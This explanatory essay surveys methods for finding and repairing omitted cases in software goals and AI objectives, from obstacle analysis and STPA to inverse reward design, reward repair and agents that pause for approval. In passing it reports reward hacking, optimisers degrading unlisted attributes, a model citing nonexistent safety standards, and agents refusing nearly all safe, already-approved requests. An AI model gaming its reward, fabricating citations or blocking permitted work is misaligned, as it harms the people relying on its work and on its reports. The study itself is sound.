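In *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde name missing requirements as a major source of software failure and blame these gaps on poor anticipation of what could go wrong. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) explained in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that first drafts of goals are usually too ideal because they assume that people, devices and programs will all behave as expected. For example, a scientific journal might set the goal that every reviewer returns a review within four weeks, but a reviewer may be wrong about the deadline, lose the request or receive a file that won't open.

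Conditions like these are obstacles, and van Lamsweerde and Letier showed how to derive them by logic. Let G be the goal and Dom everything the engineers know about the world in which the system will work. A condition O is an obstacle to G if it passes two tests:

- O and Dom together imply that G fails.
- O does not contradict Dom, so it could really happen.

Suppose the ticket agency's goal is that whenever demand rises, the program adds servers within ten minutes. The derivation goes like this:

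1. Negate the goal. At some time demand rises, and the program adds no servers for ten minutes.
2. Find something that must be true before the program adds servers. By its own rule, average processor use has to be above 70 per cent.
3. Put the failure of that condition into the negated goal. At some time demand rises, and processor use stays at or below 70 per cent for ten minutes.
4. Repeat the process for processor use, which is high only when the servers are computing rather than waiting. The obstacle becomes more specific: demand rises, the servers spend their time waiting, and processor use falls.
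5. Check that this could happen by looking for a sequence of events that would produce it. A locked database would.

The condition in step 3 also covers harmless cases, such as a small rise in demand that takes processor use from 35 to 45 per cent. The agency wouldn't want more servers in that case, so the derivation also shows that the goal requires too much.

The engineers could identify the locked-database case without an incident log, but someone had to supply the fact in step 4. Van Lamsweerde and Letier expect engineers to collect such facts from experts during the analysis. If the engineers had instead recorded in Dom that processor use always rises with demand, they would have rejected the correct obstacle as impossible in step 5. They probably chose to measure processor use because they believed it always rises with demand.

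A set of obstacles is complete if the goal G is certain to hold, given the domain knowledge Dom, whenever none of them occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an aircraft example based on a real incident. The aircraft's software enables reverse thrust on landing only if the wheels are turning, on the assumption that they always turn when the plane is moving along the runway. The engineers know that the wheels turn only if they are out, not blocked and not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water), which gives three obstacles. The list is complete only if the engineers also know that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning, so a proof of completeness can be wrong if their knowledge is wrong.

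Rules of thumb take less work and don't require formal logic, but they can't guarantee a complete list of omitted cases. If a program has to monitor something, for example, engineers can consider that the information may be missing, late or false, or that the program may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The last possibility describes the agency's program well.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their techniques on London's computerised ambulance dispatch system, which had failed in October and again in November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report, derived the obstacles to them and compared these with what had gone wrong. The obstacles included the problems in both failures and many others that could have happened but didn't. One was that a crew might take an order meant for another ambulance, and poor handling of this had caused many of the reported failures.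 The test is weak evidence that the techniques can foresee problems, because the researchers had already read the inquiry report. A stronger test would give analysts only documents written before the failures.

### Conflicts between goals

Goals that are sound individually can still conflict. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) gives the example of a mine pump that should run when the water is high and stop when there is methane in the air. The pump can meet both goals on most days, but not when high water and methane occur together. Researchers call such a situation a boundary condition. Given the properties of the domain, it makes the goals impossible to achieve together, but dropping any one goal would make the rest compatible. An obstacle is a boundary condition for a single goal.

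Recovery rules are a good place to look for boundary conditions. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70 to carry its load. It has two goals: to remove every server that fails its health check and to keep enough servers for the load. These goals conflict if more than 30 servers fail the check at once. Amazon's load balancers had this type of conflict in October 2025.

A program can search for boundary conditions if engineers write the goals in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true now, next, always or eventually. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) describes an earlier search that used a genetic algorithm. It treated each formula as a chromosome and the formula's parts as genes, then combined and mutated the formulas to produce new candidates. The search is heuristic, so it can miss boundary conditions.

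The search can also produce unhelpful boundary conditions. A valid one for the mine is that the water is high and the pump is off at the next step, or that at some time there is methane and the pump is on at the next step. This is little more than a statement that one of the goals has failed. An engineer needs the shorter version, high water and methane together, so the number of formulas is a poor measure of how many omitted cases a search has found. The search also combines only conditions that appear in the goals and in Dom, so it could not have produced a case involving methane if nobody had mentioned methane.

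### Asking how each action could be unsafe

Many older methods of hazard analysis start from a component that breaks. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the instructions that one part of a system gives another, because these can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps:

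1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which part controls which and what feedback it receives.
3. For every control action, ask how it could lead to a hazard. The answers are unsafe control actions.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain what could cause each unsafe action or hazard.

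The third step asks four questions about each action. For the agency's action "remove two servers", the answers might be:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the program does not do it? | Idle servers run up costs all night |
| What if doing it causes a hazard? | Capacity falls while buyers are waiting |
| What if it happens too early, too late or out of order? | The program removes servers that are still completing orders |
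| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | The program repeats the removal until four servers are left |

The second answer describes the omitted case, and an analyst who had never heard of a locked database could reach it, because the third step leaves causes until later. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains this in applying the method to advanced AI. In the fourth step, the analyst asks what could make the program remove servers while buyers wait. One answer is a measurement that makes waiting servers look idle.

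Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that even a system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas, who pioneered STPA and wrote its handbook, say it takes less time than older methods, finds more causal scenarios and is particularly good at finding those that involve software. They are not neutral, but the number of scenarios would be weak evidence even from a neutral source, because analysts using STPA ask four questions about every action and are bound to produce long lists. A more convincing comparison would give two teams the same documents and the same number of hours, then count how many later accidents each team had anticipated.

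### Language models as analysts

Since much of STPA is repetitive, researchers have tried giving parts of it to language models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked it to list 50 unsafe control actions. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of them correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. In earlier trials with older models, about half of the output or less was correct.

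The model did even better on loss scenarios, with 49 out of 50 rated correct and useful. But 22 of these concerned hazards from other systems, which the researchers had included in the prompt. One was a communication error that prevented a satellite from collecting data, which seems unlikely to help someone who designs wheel brakes. If such scenarios are not counted as useful, the score falls to 27 out of 50. The trial also couldn't measure missed hazards, because the researchers requested a fixed number and had no complete list for comparison.

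The model did find some omissions by experts. In a separate task, it matched hazards to losses in the handbook's own examples and proposed several links that were missing from the handbook. For instance, the handbook had no link between a non-patient's unnecessary exposure to radiation and physical injury to a non-patient.

In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) measured omissions directly, though at an earlier stage of the analysis. They had language models list the sensors, controllers and actuators described in 100 patents. One query found 65.6 per cent of these components on average, and four differently worded queries together found 92.1 per cent. Further queries checked each candidate, and a majority vote removed invented ones.

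If each query had missed components independently, four queries would have left only 0.344⁴, or 1.4 per cent, unfound. The actual share was 7.9 per cent, so some components must be hard to find however the question is worded. Missing a controller is serious because the analysis then omits all its control actions. The percentages also cover only components that the patents describe. Someone looking for an omitted case can't share Chen and Fleming's assumption that the document contains everything relevant.

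*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents a model from skipping questions. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and question, and the model must fill each one with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The model still writes the list of controllers freely, and the tool creates no slots for any controller the model leaves out.

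Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse its own design and compared the results with 21 principles for good analysis and eight for governing the tool. A strong pair of models recovered 18 of the analysis principles and all eight governance principles, while a weaker pair recovered 12 and three. The instructions for the run already contained the governance principles, so recovering them is only weak evidence that the tool can discover them. However, in a separate test the tool raised the most hazards of this kind when its instructions contained no principles.

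Tetteh and colleagues also warn that a model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, and their tool checks for unverified standards before it lets anyone distribute a report. Comparing the output of several models is difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A later version compared words, but its match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compared meanings. Any measured rate of missed hazards therefore depends heavily on how the researchers decide that two descriptions match.

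### Simulation aimed at rare events

Simulators can combine many conditions over many steps and so produce situations that nobody described, but random runs find the dangerous ones slowly. If a failure occurs in one run in 10,000, the chance of missing it in n runs is 0.9999ⁿ, so engineers need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Reweighted sampling, also known as importance sampling, makes rare conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose the website fails only if a rush of buyers coincides with a locked database, and each has an independent probability of 1 in 100. The engineers raise both probabilities to 1 in 2, so the two coincide in a quarter of the runs. Now 11 runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, about 2,700 times fewer than before. To estimate its real probability, they multiply the share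 of runs that fail by the ratio of the real to the artificial probabilities:

0.25 × (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0001

This gives the correct answer of 1 in 10,000. The saving is so large because the engineers knew which two conditions to make common. If they had changed only the probability of a rush, they would have needed about 600 runs.

Adaptive stress testing reduces the need to know beforehand which disturbances lead to failure. A learning program chooses the disturbances at each step of the simulation. It receives a reward for bringing the system closer to failure and a penalty for choosing improbable disturbances, so it favours likelier routes to failure. The method produces examples of failures but does not by itself estimate how often they happen.

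If a failure requires four particular disturbances in a row, and there are ten to choose from at each step, there are 10,000 possible sequences. If a queue grows longer after every correct choice, the program can find the whole sequence in at most 40 trials by testing the ten options at each step. If nothing visible changes until the end, it has to try complete sequences without guidance, up to all 10,000. Overloads usually give this kind of signal as they build up, but leap-day faults don't, because the system works normally on 28 February.

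Neither technique can find a locked database if the simulated one never locks.

### Stress tests of written specifications

Companies that develop language models write documents, often called model specifications, that state how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and contradictions in these documents by generating requests in which two values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request, plus two versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half.

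This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the researchers selected a varied set of about 300,000 and gave them to twelve models. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the standard deviation of these scores to measure disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

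OpenAI trains its models to follow the same specification, so they should answer similarly when it is clear. If it doesn't address a question or contradicts itself, training gives inconsistent signals and the models may answer differently, so disagreement can point to a gap. But models can also disagree because one of them breaks a clear rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore had three models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the specification. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five, so it judged some of its own answers. When the answers vary widely and the judges find fault with all five, the specification is the more likely cause, because at least one answer would probably have complied with a clear rule.

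| Scenarios (1,000 from each group) | All five answers pass | All five answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Someone who reads 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly would therefore find 51 in which all five answers were flagged, compared with 11 in a random 1,000. In another comparison, the share of such scenarios rose from 0.7 per cent where disagreement was low to 9.7 per cent where it was high. These figures depend on the judges, who agreed only about 70 per cent of the time. If one judge's objection is enough, instead of a majority, the 9.7 per cent becomes 49.4 per cent.

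A filter based on disagreement between models will miss any case in which they all make the same mistake. For instance, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the specification's rule that models should present any point of view. That judgement is debatable, but disagreement among these models would not have revealed the case.

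The scenarios were new because a model invented their details, but nearly all involved a conflict between two values. A case in which a specification fails to cover a date or a power cut would appear among them only by chance.

### Rehearsals in working systems

In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of the working system or a full copy of it and watch what happens. They might switch off a server, slow down a network connection or make one program return an error to another. This runs error handlers and fallbacks that don't normally run, including any that contain the kind of simple mistakes Yuan and colleagues found behind many catastrophic failures.

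Engineers choose a fault to introduce and then observe its effects. If Slack's engineers had slowed the connection between their web servers and databases in a realistic copy of their system, they could have seen processor use drop, servers disappear and dashboards stop working, without having to list these effects beforehand.

Engineers usually keep such tests small to protect their customers, which limits what they can find. Switching off one server in 1,000 shows whether its work moves to other servers, but not what happens when hundreds fail together. Engineers have to test that in a copy of the system large enough to strain its shared parts.

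To test conditions tied to a date, such as a leap day, engineers can set the clocks forward, preferably in an isolated copy of the system, since a machine whose clock is months ahead may reject other machines' certificates as expired. The test also has to include the actions that could fail on that date. On Azure in 2012, a leap-day test would have failed at once if it started a new virtual machine, but it would have passed if it only left existing ones running past midnight.

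Engineers also need users' traffic to simulate the first working day of the year. They can record it on that day and replay it later at a higher volume. Multiplying an ordinary Monday's traffic would be easier but would leave out the unusually large downloads that Slack's apps make after a holiday.

### Finding cases that nobody has listed

All these methods can produce new combinations of known conditions. They differ more in whether they can reveal a condition or effect that nobody has described.

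| Method | Where its cases come from | Can it go beyond what people have described? |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle analysis | A goal and known facts | Only if the analysis prompts someone to supply a new fact |
| Search for boundary conditions | Conditions named in the goals and known facts | No |
| STPA | A control diagram and four questions | Partly, because it finds unsafe actions before their causes |
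| Rare-event simulation | The simulator's inputs and rules | No |
| Specification stress tests | A list of values and a model that writes scenarios | Sometimes, because the model adds details |
| Fault injection | A real system and a chosen fault | Yes for the effects, no for the fault |

Interactive Brokers' margin rule shows how much a method can depend on what people believe. The rule is meant to ensure that a customer's deposit covers the largest possible loss. A deposit equal to the full price does this only if the price can't fall below zero, so obstacle analysis finds the omitted case, a negative price, in one step. The engineers then have to decide whether one is possible. In 2019 many would have said no and dismissed the obstacle, but they would have had to keep it after the exchange's notice of 3 April 2020.

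With STPA, the choice of diagram matters more. An analyst studying Waymo's cars might ask what happens if a remote worker's confirmation comes too late. If the diagram shows one car and one worker, the answer is a single stopped car, which sounds tolerable. If it shows a fleet sharing a small group of workers, the analyst is much more likely to think of hundreds of stopped cars.

Azure's leap-day fault would have been easy to derive from the line of code that calculated the certificate's expiry date, but a cloud service contains an enormous number of such lines. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend an exhaustive search only for high-priority goals, such as safety, and few teams would have given an internal certificate's expiry date that priority. A rehearsal with the clock set to 29 February could have exposed the fault without anyone knowing about the line, if somebody had thought of the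 date and started a new virtual machine.

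## Tests of methods for repairing an incomplete objective

Engineers who find an omitted case can add a clause for it to the objective, which covers that case and perhaps a few like it. Researchers have also proposed broader repairs, some of which should help a system act sensibly in cases that nobody has listed, while others limit the harm it can do in such cases.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

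A designer who writes an objective usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a machine should treat the objective as evidence of what she wanted in those situations, instead of as a definition of what she wants everywhere. They assume that the probability of her writing a given proxy is proportional to

exp(β × V)

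where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. With β = 1, she is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write one proxy as another whose behaviour is worth 2 less. The machine can observe the proxy but not the true reward, so it works backwards with Bayes' rule and gives a probability to every candidate for the true reward.

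In the experiments, a simulated robot had to cross a grid to a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training map contained dirt and grass but no lava, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. Because the robot could not touch lava in training, the designer's proxy was equally likely whatever the true value of lava was, and the inference left the robot's uncertainty about that value unchanged.

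It still has to use this uncertainty when it chooses a route. Suppose that each step costs 1, that the direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, and that a detour takes ten steps. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava:

| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

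A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidate reward functions goes straight over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst candidate, so it takes the detour. A follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes such policies more generally as choosing actions whose possible rewards vary little.

The researchers then tested the robot on maps with 5 per cent lava and measured in how many runs it entered the lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate reading for lava that the designer had not considered. In the harder versions, it had only 50 raw numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot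 was then fairly likely to meet at least one lava square labelled as a target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to work from behaviour planned on the labels instead of the raw numbers.

The designer doesn't have to foresee lava, but the robot's readings must distinguish lava from what it encountered in training, and its candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward. The ticket agency's program would fail the first condition. Its only reading was 8 per cent on both the sale morning and a quiet night, so the morning would not have looked new.

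Reserves pose a different problem, because the method assumes that the designer liked what the proxy did in training. If a program released idle servers throughout a year without surges, the method would count this as evidence that the designer did not value idle servers. The method is better at avoiding unfamiliar things than at preserving familiar things that become valuable only in unfamiliar conditions.

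Caution can also create new problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good, such as a giant pot of gold. The robot also needs a reference point for comparing rewards. In a preliminary trial, its average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps still offered similar routes. In a blackout, falling back on the usual behaviour may be wrong.

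### Correcting a reward from preferences

Another approach keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, write the repaired reward as

repaired reward = proxy + g

where g is a correction that a neural network learns for each change of state. The method repeats four steps:

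1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record its behaviour and that of a reference agent, such as one that an organisation used before.
3. Ask a judge which of two records is better.
4. Adjust g until the repaired reward agrees with the judge, as far as possible.

A standard formula gives the probability that the judge prefers record A to record B as 1/(1 + e^(B − A)), where A and B are the records' total rewards. In the earlier example of a car that stops on a ramp, the average speed was 25 metres a second if the car merged and 27.3 if it stopped. If these were the total rewards, merging would have a 9 per cent chance of being preferred under the proxy. When judges choose merging anyway, a correction of −5 for stopping raises that chance to 94 per cent.

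Raising the reward for merging would satisfy the judges equally well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that favours lowering the reward for the worse record, because most of the failures they have in mind come from proxies that score bad behaviour too highly. A second penalty keeps g near zero on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both penalties fade over time, in case these assumptions are wrong.

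On the reward-hacking benchmarks of Pan and colleagues, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer preferences to perform well. However, the judge was a simulation that sampled its answers from the preference formula. The tests therefore support the claim that a few corrections can repair a proxy once somebody recognises the bad behaviour, but they don't measure how reliably people recognise it.

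The records must also include the rare condition. People who compare two systems over a year without a surge will prefer the one that rented out its reserve, which reinforces the proxy's mistake. Even a record with a surge may not be enough. In the earlier example, renting out the reserve earned 3,650 a year and a surge cost 50,000. A judge who sees a surge will prefer the system that kept its reserve, but this choice shows only that the surge cost more than 3,650. A correction of 4,000 would be consistent with that choice. With a surge on one day in 1,000, though, that correction would put the expected loss at 4 a day, compared with 10 a day in rent, so the repaired system would still release the reserve. The system would keep the reserve only if the correction exceeded 10,000. Judges could establish that the surge cost more than this if they were asked to compare it with larger sums of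 rent.

### Holding still and moving slowly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that full optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, and they also analysed two remedies. The first is to optimise the proxy while holding every omitted attribute at its present value. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed.

Suppose a recommendation website scores 1 on revenue, 7 on engagement quality, and 5 each on diversity and well-being. If diversity and well-being are held fixed, the site can move revenue and engagement quality to 5 each, which raises the total from 18 to 20. But if revenue and engagement quality are both 1 and diversity and well-being are both 7, the site cannot raise the total while holding diversity and well-being fixed, even though dividing the same budget differently among all four would raise it from 16 to 20.

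An engineer who knows that a reserve matters can forbid the program to release it. To protect attributes nobody has listed, the program would have to limit its effect on everything, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do reliably. Forbidding release also creates problems. A program that must always keep ten servers idle can't use them in a surge, and ten may be too few after traffic has doubled.

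The second remedy is for a person to inspect the system at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to put the freed resources into the proxy's attributes. The person chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity, where a little more of the budget adds the most utility. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain within some distance of the current state, so the system is safe between inspections if

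speed of change × time between inspections ≤ that distance

The two remedies work best together. At each inspection, the person lets the robot trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one and freezes the others. If a website's four attributes have values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, the first round changes a 1 and a 7 into two 5s, and the second round does the same with the other pair. The total rises from 16 to 20, the highest possible within the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given diminishing returns, this procedure reaches the best state in general.

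The person in this model can see the state and knows what each attribute is worth. When a condition is rare, people usually don't know what each attribute is worth. Suppose a program releases one of ten spare servers every 30 days, and an engineer checks costs and service each time. If surges come on one day in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that all ten servers will be gone before the first surge. The engineer would then have checked carefully ten times and seen costs fall while service stayed the same.

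Slow changes and frequent inspections help only if someone can see the problem before it does harm. In this example, the engineer would have to watch the number of spare servers and know why they are there. Otherwise, frequent updates may make things worse, because an engineer who revises the objective after every quiet month will have more and more evidence that the reserve wastes money.

### Requirements that bend

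When unusual conditions make a requirement impossible to meet, a system needs rules for what it may give up. *RELAX*, by Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, presents a language for requirements that a self-managing system may loosen temporarily. Engineers first mark as invariants the requirements that must always hold, then rewrite the others with phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE.

In one example, an office system has to copy Alice's business contacts to all her devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes after that. A broken network would make this impossible. The rewritten requirement has these parts:

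- Action: start copying AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER Alice arrives, then repeat it at intervals AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 30 minutes.
- ENV, the conditions that matter: Alice's location and the interval between copies.
- MON, what the system can measure: motion sensors and network sensors.
- REL, how the measurements reveal the conditions: motion sensors give Alice's location, and network sensors give the interval.

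An optional DEP entry lists other requirements that the loosening would affect. The language is based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An interval of 31 minutes would satisfy the requirement almost completely, and one of 50 minutes would satisfy it less well.

The main advantage over ordinary exceptions is that engineers don't have to list every cause of a delay or every response to it. They still have to recognise that the requirement might fail and name a sensor that would detect the failure. Even if the agency had written its rule as a load AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 50 per cent, the program would still have removed servers on the morning of the sale. An invariant against removing servers while buyers were waiting would have stopped it, but only if the program had a measurement of waiting buyers.

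Whittle and colleagues applied the language to plans for a smart home that looks after an elderly woman. Their case study shows that engineers can write such requirements, but they did not measure a running system. One of their loosened requirements also leaves a gap. They call the woman's minimum intake of liquid life-critical, yet the rewritten requirement only requires the system to come as close as possible to the minimum and to reach it EVENTUALLY. EVENTUALLY sets no deadline, so the system could leave her thirsty for days without formally breaking the requirement. An invariant limit on the delay would close this gap.

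### Handing over to a simpler controller

Instead of repairing a complicated controller's objective, engineers can put a simpler controller beside it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an arrangement with three parts:

- a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which may do no more than bring the machine to a halt
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

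The monitor can return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable again, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the main controller's job. A delivery robot's safe controller, for example, has to be able to stop the robot but doesn't have to be able to make deliveries.

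The monitor must act while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop, so the monitor must hand over to the safe controller at least 2 metres from the wall. On a wet floor the brakes are half as effective, and the robot needs 4 metres. If the designers always use the 4-metre limit, the robot can't work at full speed near a wall, even though the floor is almost always dry. If they forget wet floors and use the 2-metre limit, the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 metres a second on the first wet day.

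*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) aims to reduce this drawback. While the robot runs, the method recalculates the region from which the robot can recover, and it can switch between several safe controllers. The researchers tested it on a path-following robot, first in two simulators and then on physical hardware. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when its main controller had learned by imitating examples. The results are encouraging for the faults tested. The paper also notes that a rival method, the safety filter, which corrects each action as it happens, can make the controls chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

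A monitor can respond when the robot approaches the wall, whatever the cause, including causes that nobody has listed. The designers still have to know which quantity to watch, how well the safe controller works and which action is safe. Cruise's car pulled over because its fallback treated leaving the lane as the safe action, which was wrong with a person underneath.

### Thresholds and dated overrides

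A threshold that stops automatic action, like Azure's limit on servers out of use, can work without a second controller. The engineer has to choose a number low enough to contain a spreading fault but high enough to avoid frequent false alarms. For the earlier cluster of 1,000 servers, with an average of one independent hardware fault a day, the choice looks like this:

| Failures in one day that stop automatic repair | Average time between false alarms |
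|---|---|
| 3 | 12 days |
| 5 | 9 months |
| 10 | 9 million days |

A threshold of ten barely reduces ordinary performance. But if the cluster grows to 5,000 servers and nobody changes the threshold, ten or more will fail by chance about once a month, and the engineers may be tempted to switch the threshold off. A threshold can also stop automatic repair when it is needed. If a power supply fails and shuts down 40 servers, the system should move their work elsewhere, but a threshold of ten will prevent it.

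Some thresholds switch a system from one rule to another. *Requirements-driven Dynamic Adaptation to Mitigate Runtime Uncertainties for Self-adaptive Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a railway crossing whose gates, in good light, close 4 seconds after a sensor detects a train and open 4 seconds after it leaves. If the light falls below 20 lux, a dim level, the gates may close up to 3 seconds sooner and open up to 3 seconds later. This makes the crossing safer, but drivers may wait up to 6 seconds longer for each train. The designers had to know in advance that darkness matters. If the system meets a condition for which it can't plan a response, engineers add it to the model, which helps only if the condition occurs again.

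When engineers know the date of a rare condition, they can override the normal rule in advance. The ticket agency could have told its program to keep all 20 servers from nine until noon on the day of the sale. The database would still have locked, but the servers would have been ready when it recovered. Keeping 20 extra servers for only the first three working days of January takes 60 server-days, compared with 7,300 for keeping them all year. Slack's annual reminder to request larger gateways also relies on a known date.

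An override fails if the event moves to another date and nobody updates the program. If it stays in force too long, the agency pays for servers it does not need. It may also interfere with other rules, since an instruction to keep every server could keep broken ones in service.

### Stopping to ask

When no rule fits, a system can stop and ask a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose that software agents should do this in a structured way, which they call informed abstention. The program that runs the agent checks each action before or after it takes place and pauses for one of three reasons:

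- A required input is missing or ambiguous. For example, a manager asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus, but there are two Sarahs and the manager has given no reason for the payment. (The paper uses "specification gap" for this situation alone.)
- The agent can't confirm the state of the system, for instance whether a server is running again after a restart. It makes a limited number of checks and then hands over to a person.
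- Nobody has explicitly approved an action with serious consequences, such as a $5,000 payment.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven language models on 144 invented requests about staff records and servers. The agent should have paused on 120 of these and completed the other 24. In the first condition, the instructions told the models to be efficient and not to delay. In the second, they advised the models to avoid guessing and to check that users wanted sensitive actions. The third condition kept this advice and added automatic checks. Four of the models had these results:

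| Model | Hazardous requests stopped: no advice / advice / checks | Safe requests completed: no advice / advice / checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 83% / 90% | 79% / 4% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 63% / 88% | 92% / 83% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 76% / 90% | 29% / 8% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 82% / 91% | 46% / 63% / 92% |

Across all seven models, the agents with automatic checks stopped 87.5 to 90.8 per cent of hazardous requests and completed 75 to 91.7 per cent of safe ones. Advice alone made GPT-4o and the two Claude models so cautious that they completed almost no safe requests, even when the user had already approved the action.

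The evidence about safe requests is weaker than it looks from these figures. In the third condition, the instructions also told the models not to ask again once a user had confirmed. Repeated requests for confirmation were the main problem with advice alone, so that instruction may explain much of the improvement. The 24 safe requests also probably come from only four originals, because the researchers started from 24 requests and had a language model paraphrase each one five times. They describe the evaluation as preliminary.

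Engineers using this method don't have to foresee every request, but they must specify, for each tool, which inputs it needs, which states to confirm and which actions require approval. The earlier request to renew a certificate for "the same day next year", made and approved on 29 February, could pass all three checks unless one of them tests whether the date exists.

Stopping to ask also makes work for people. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, ten of them hazardous. At the rates in this test, the checks would stop about nine of the ten, but between 82 and 248 safe actions would also not go through smoothly. If all of these actions, hazardous and safe, led to questions, people would receive between 91 and 257 questions to catch about nine hazards.

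### When questions arrive faster than answers

A team that answers questions has a limited capacity, and its delays depend on how close the workload comes to that limit. Let λ be the number of requests arriving each minute and μ the number the team can answer. If λ is larger than μ, the backlog after t minutes is

(λ − μ) × t

Suppose the team can answer 30 requests a minute and an emergency brings 40. The backlog then grows by 600 requests an hour for as long as the emergency lasts. A request that arrives after one hour has to wait 20 minutes, and one that arrives after two hours has to wait 40.

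Delays become serious even before the workload exceeds capacity, because requests do not arrive evenly. If both arrivals and answering times vary at random, and the team works like one very fast person, the average wait is λ/(μ × (μ − λ)) minutes:

| Requests a minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2 seconds |
| 27 | 18 seconds |
| 29.7 | 3.3 minutes |
| 40 | No limit |

A manager who watches the average wait on ordinary days will see 2 seconds and may conclude that the team is too large. In the earlier Waymo calculation, the backlog had an upper limit because a waiting car sent no new requests. Software agents often lack this limit because users and timers keep starting new tasks while old ones wait.

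The backlog also outlasts the emergency. If requests fall back to 20 a minute after the first hour, the team can answer ten more a minute than arrive, so it needs another hour to clear the 600.

More staff would help, but the extra people would be a reserve, and an objective that counts only ordinary days gives a reserve no value. If one condition causes most of the requests, a single answer can sometimes settle many of them, as when Waymo marks a whole region as blacked out, but someone has to build that option beforehand. Otherwise, the agents need a rule for questions that nobody answers in time. If an agent asks about a certificate that expires at midnight and gets no answer, it must either renew the certificate on a guess or let it lapse. Its designers have to decide which it should do before they know what the question will be.
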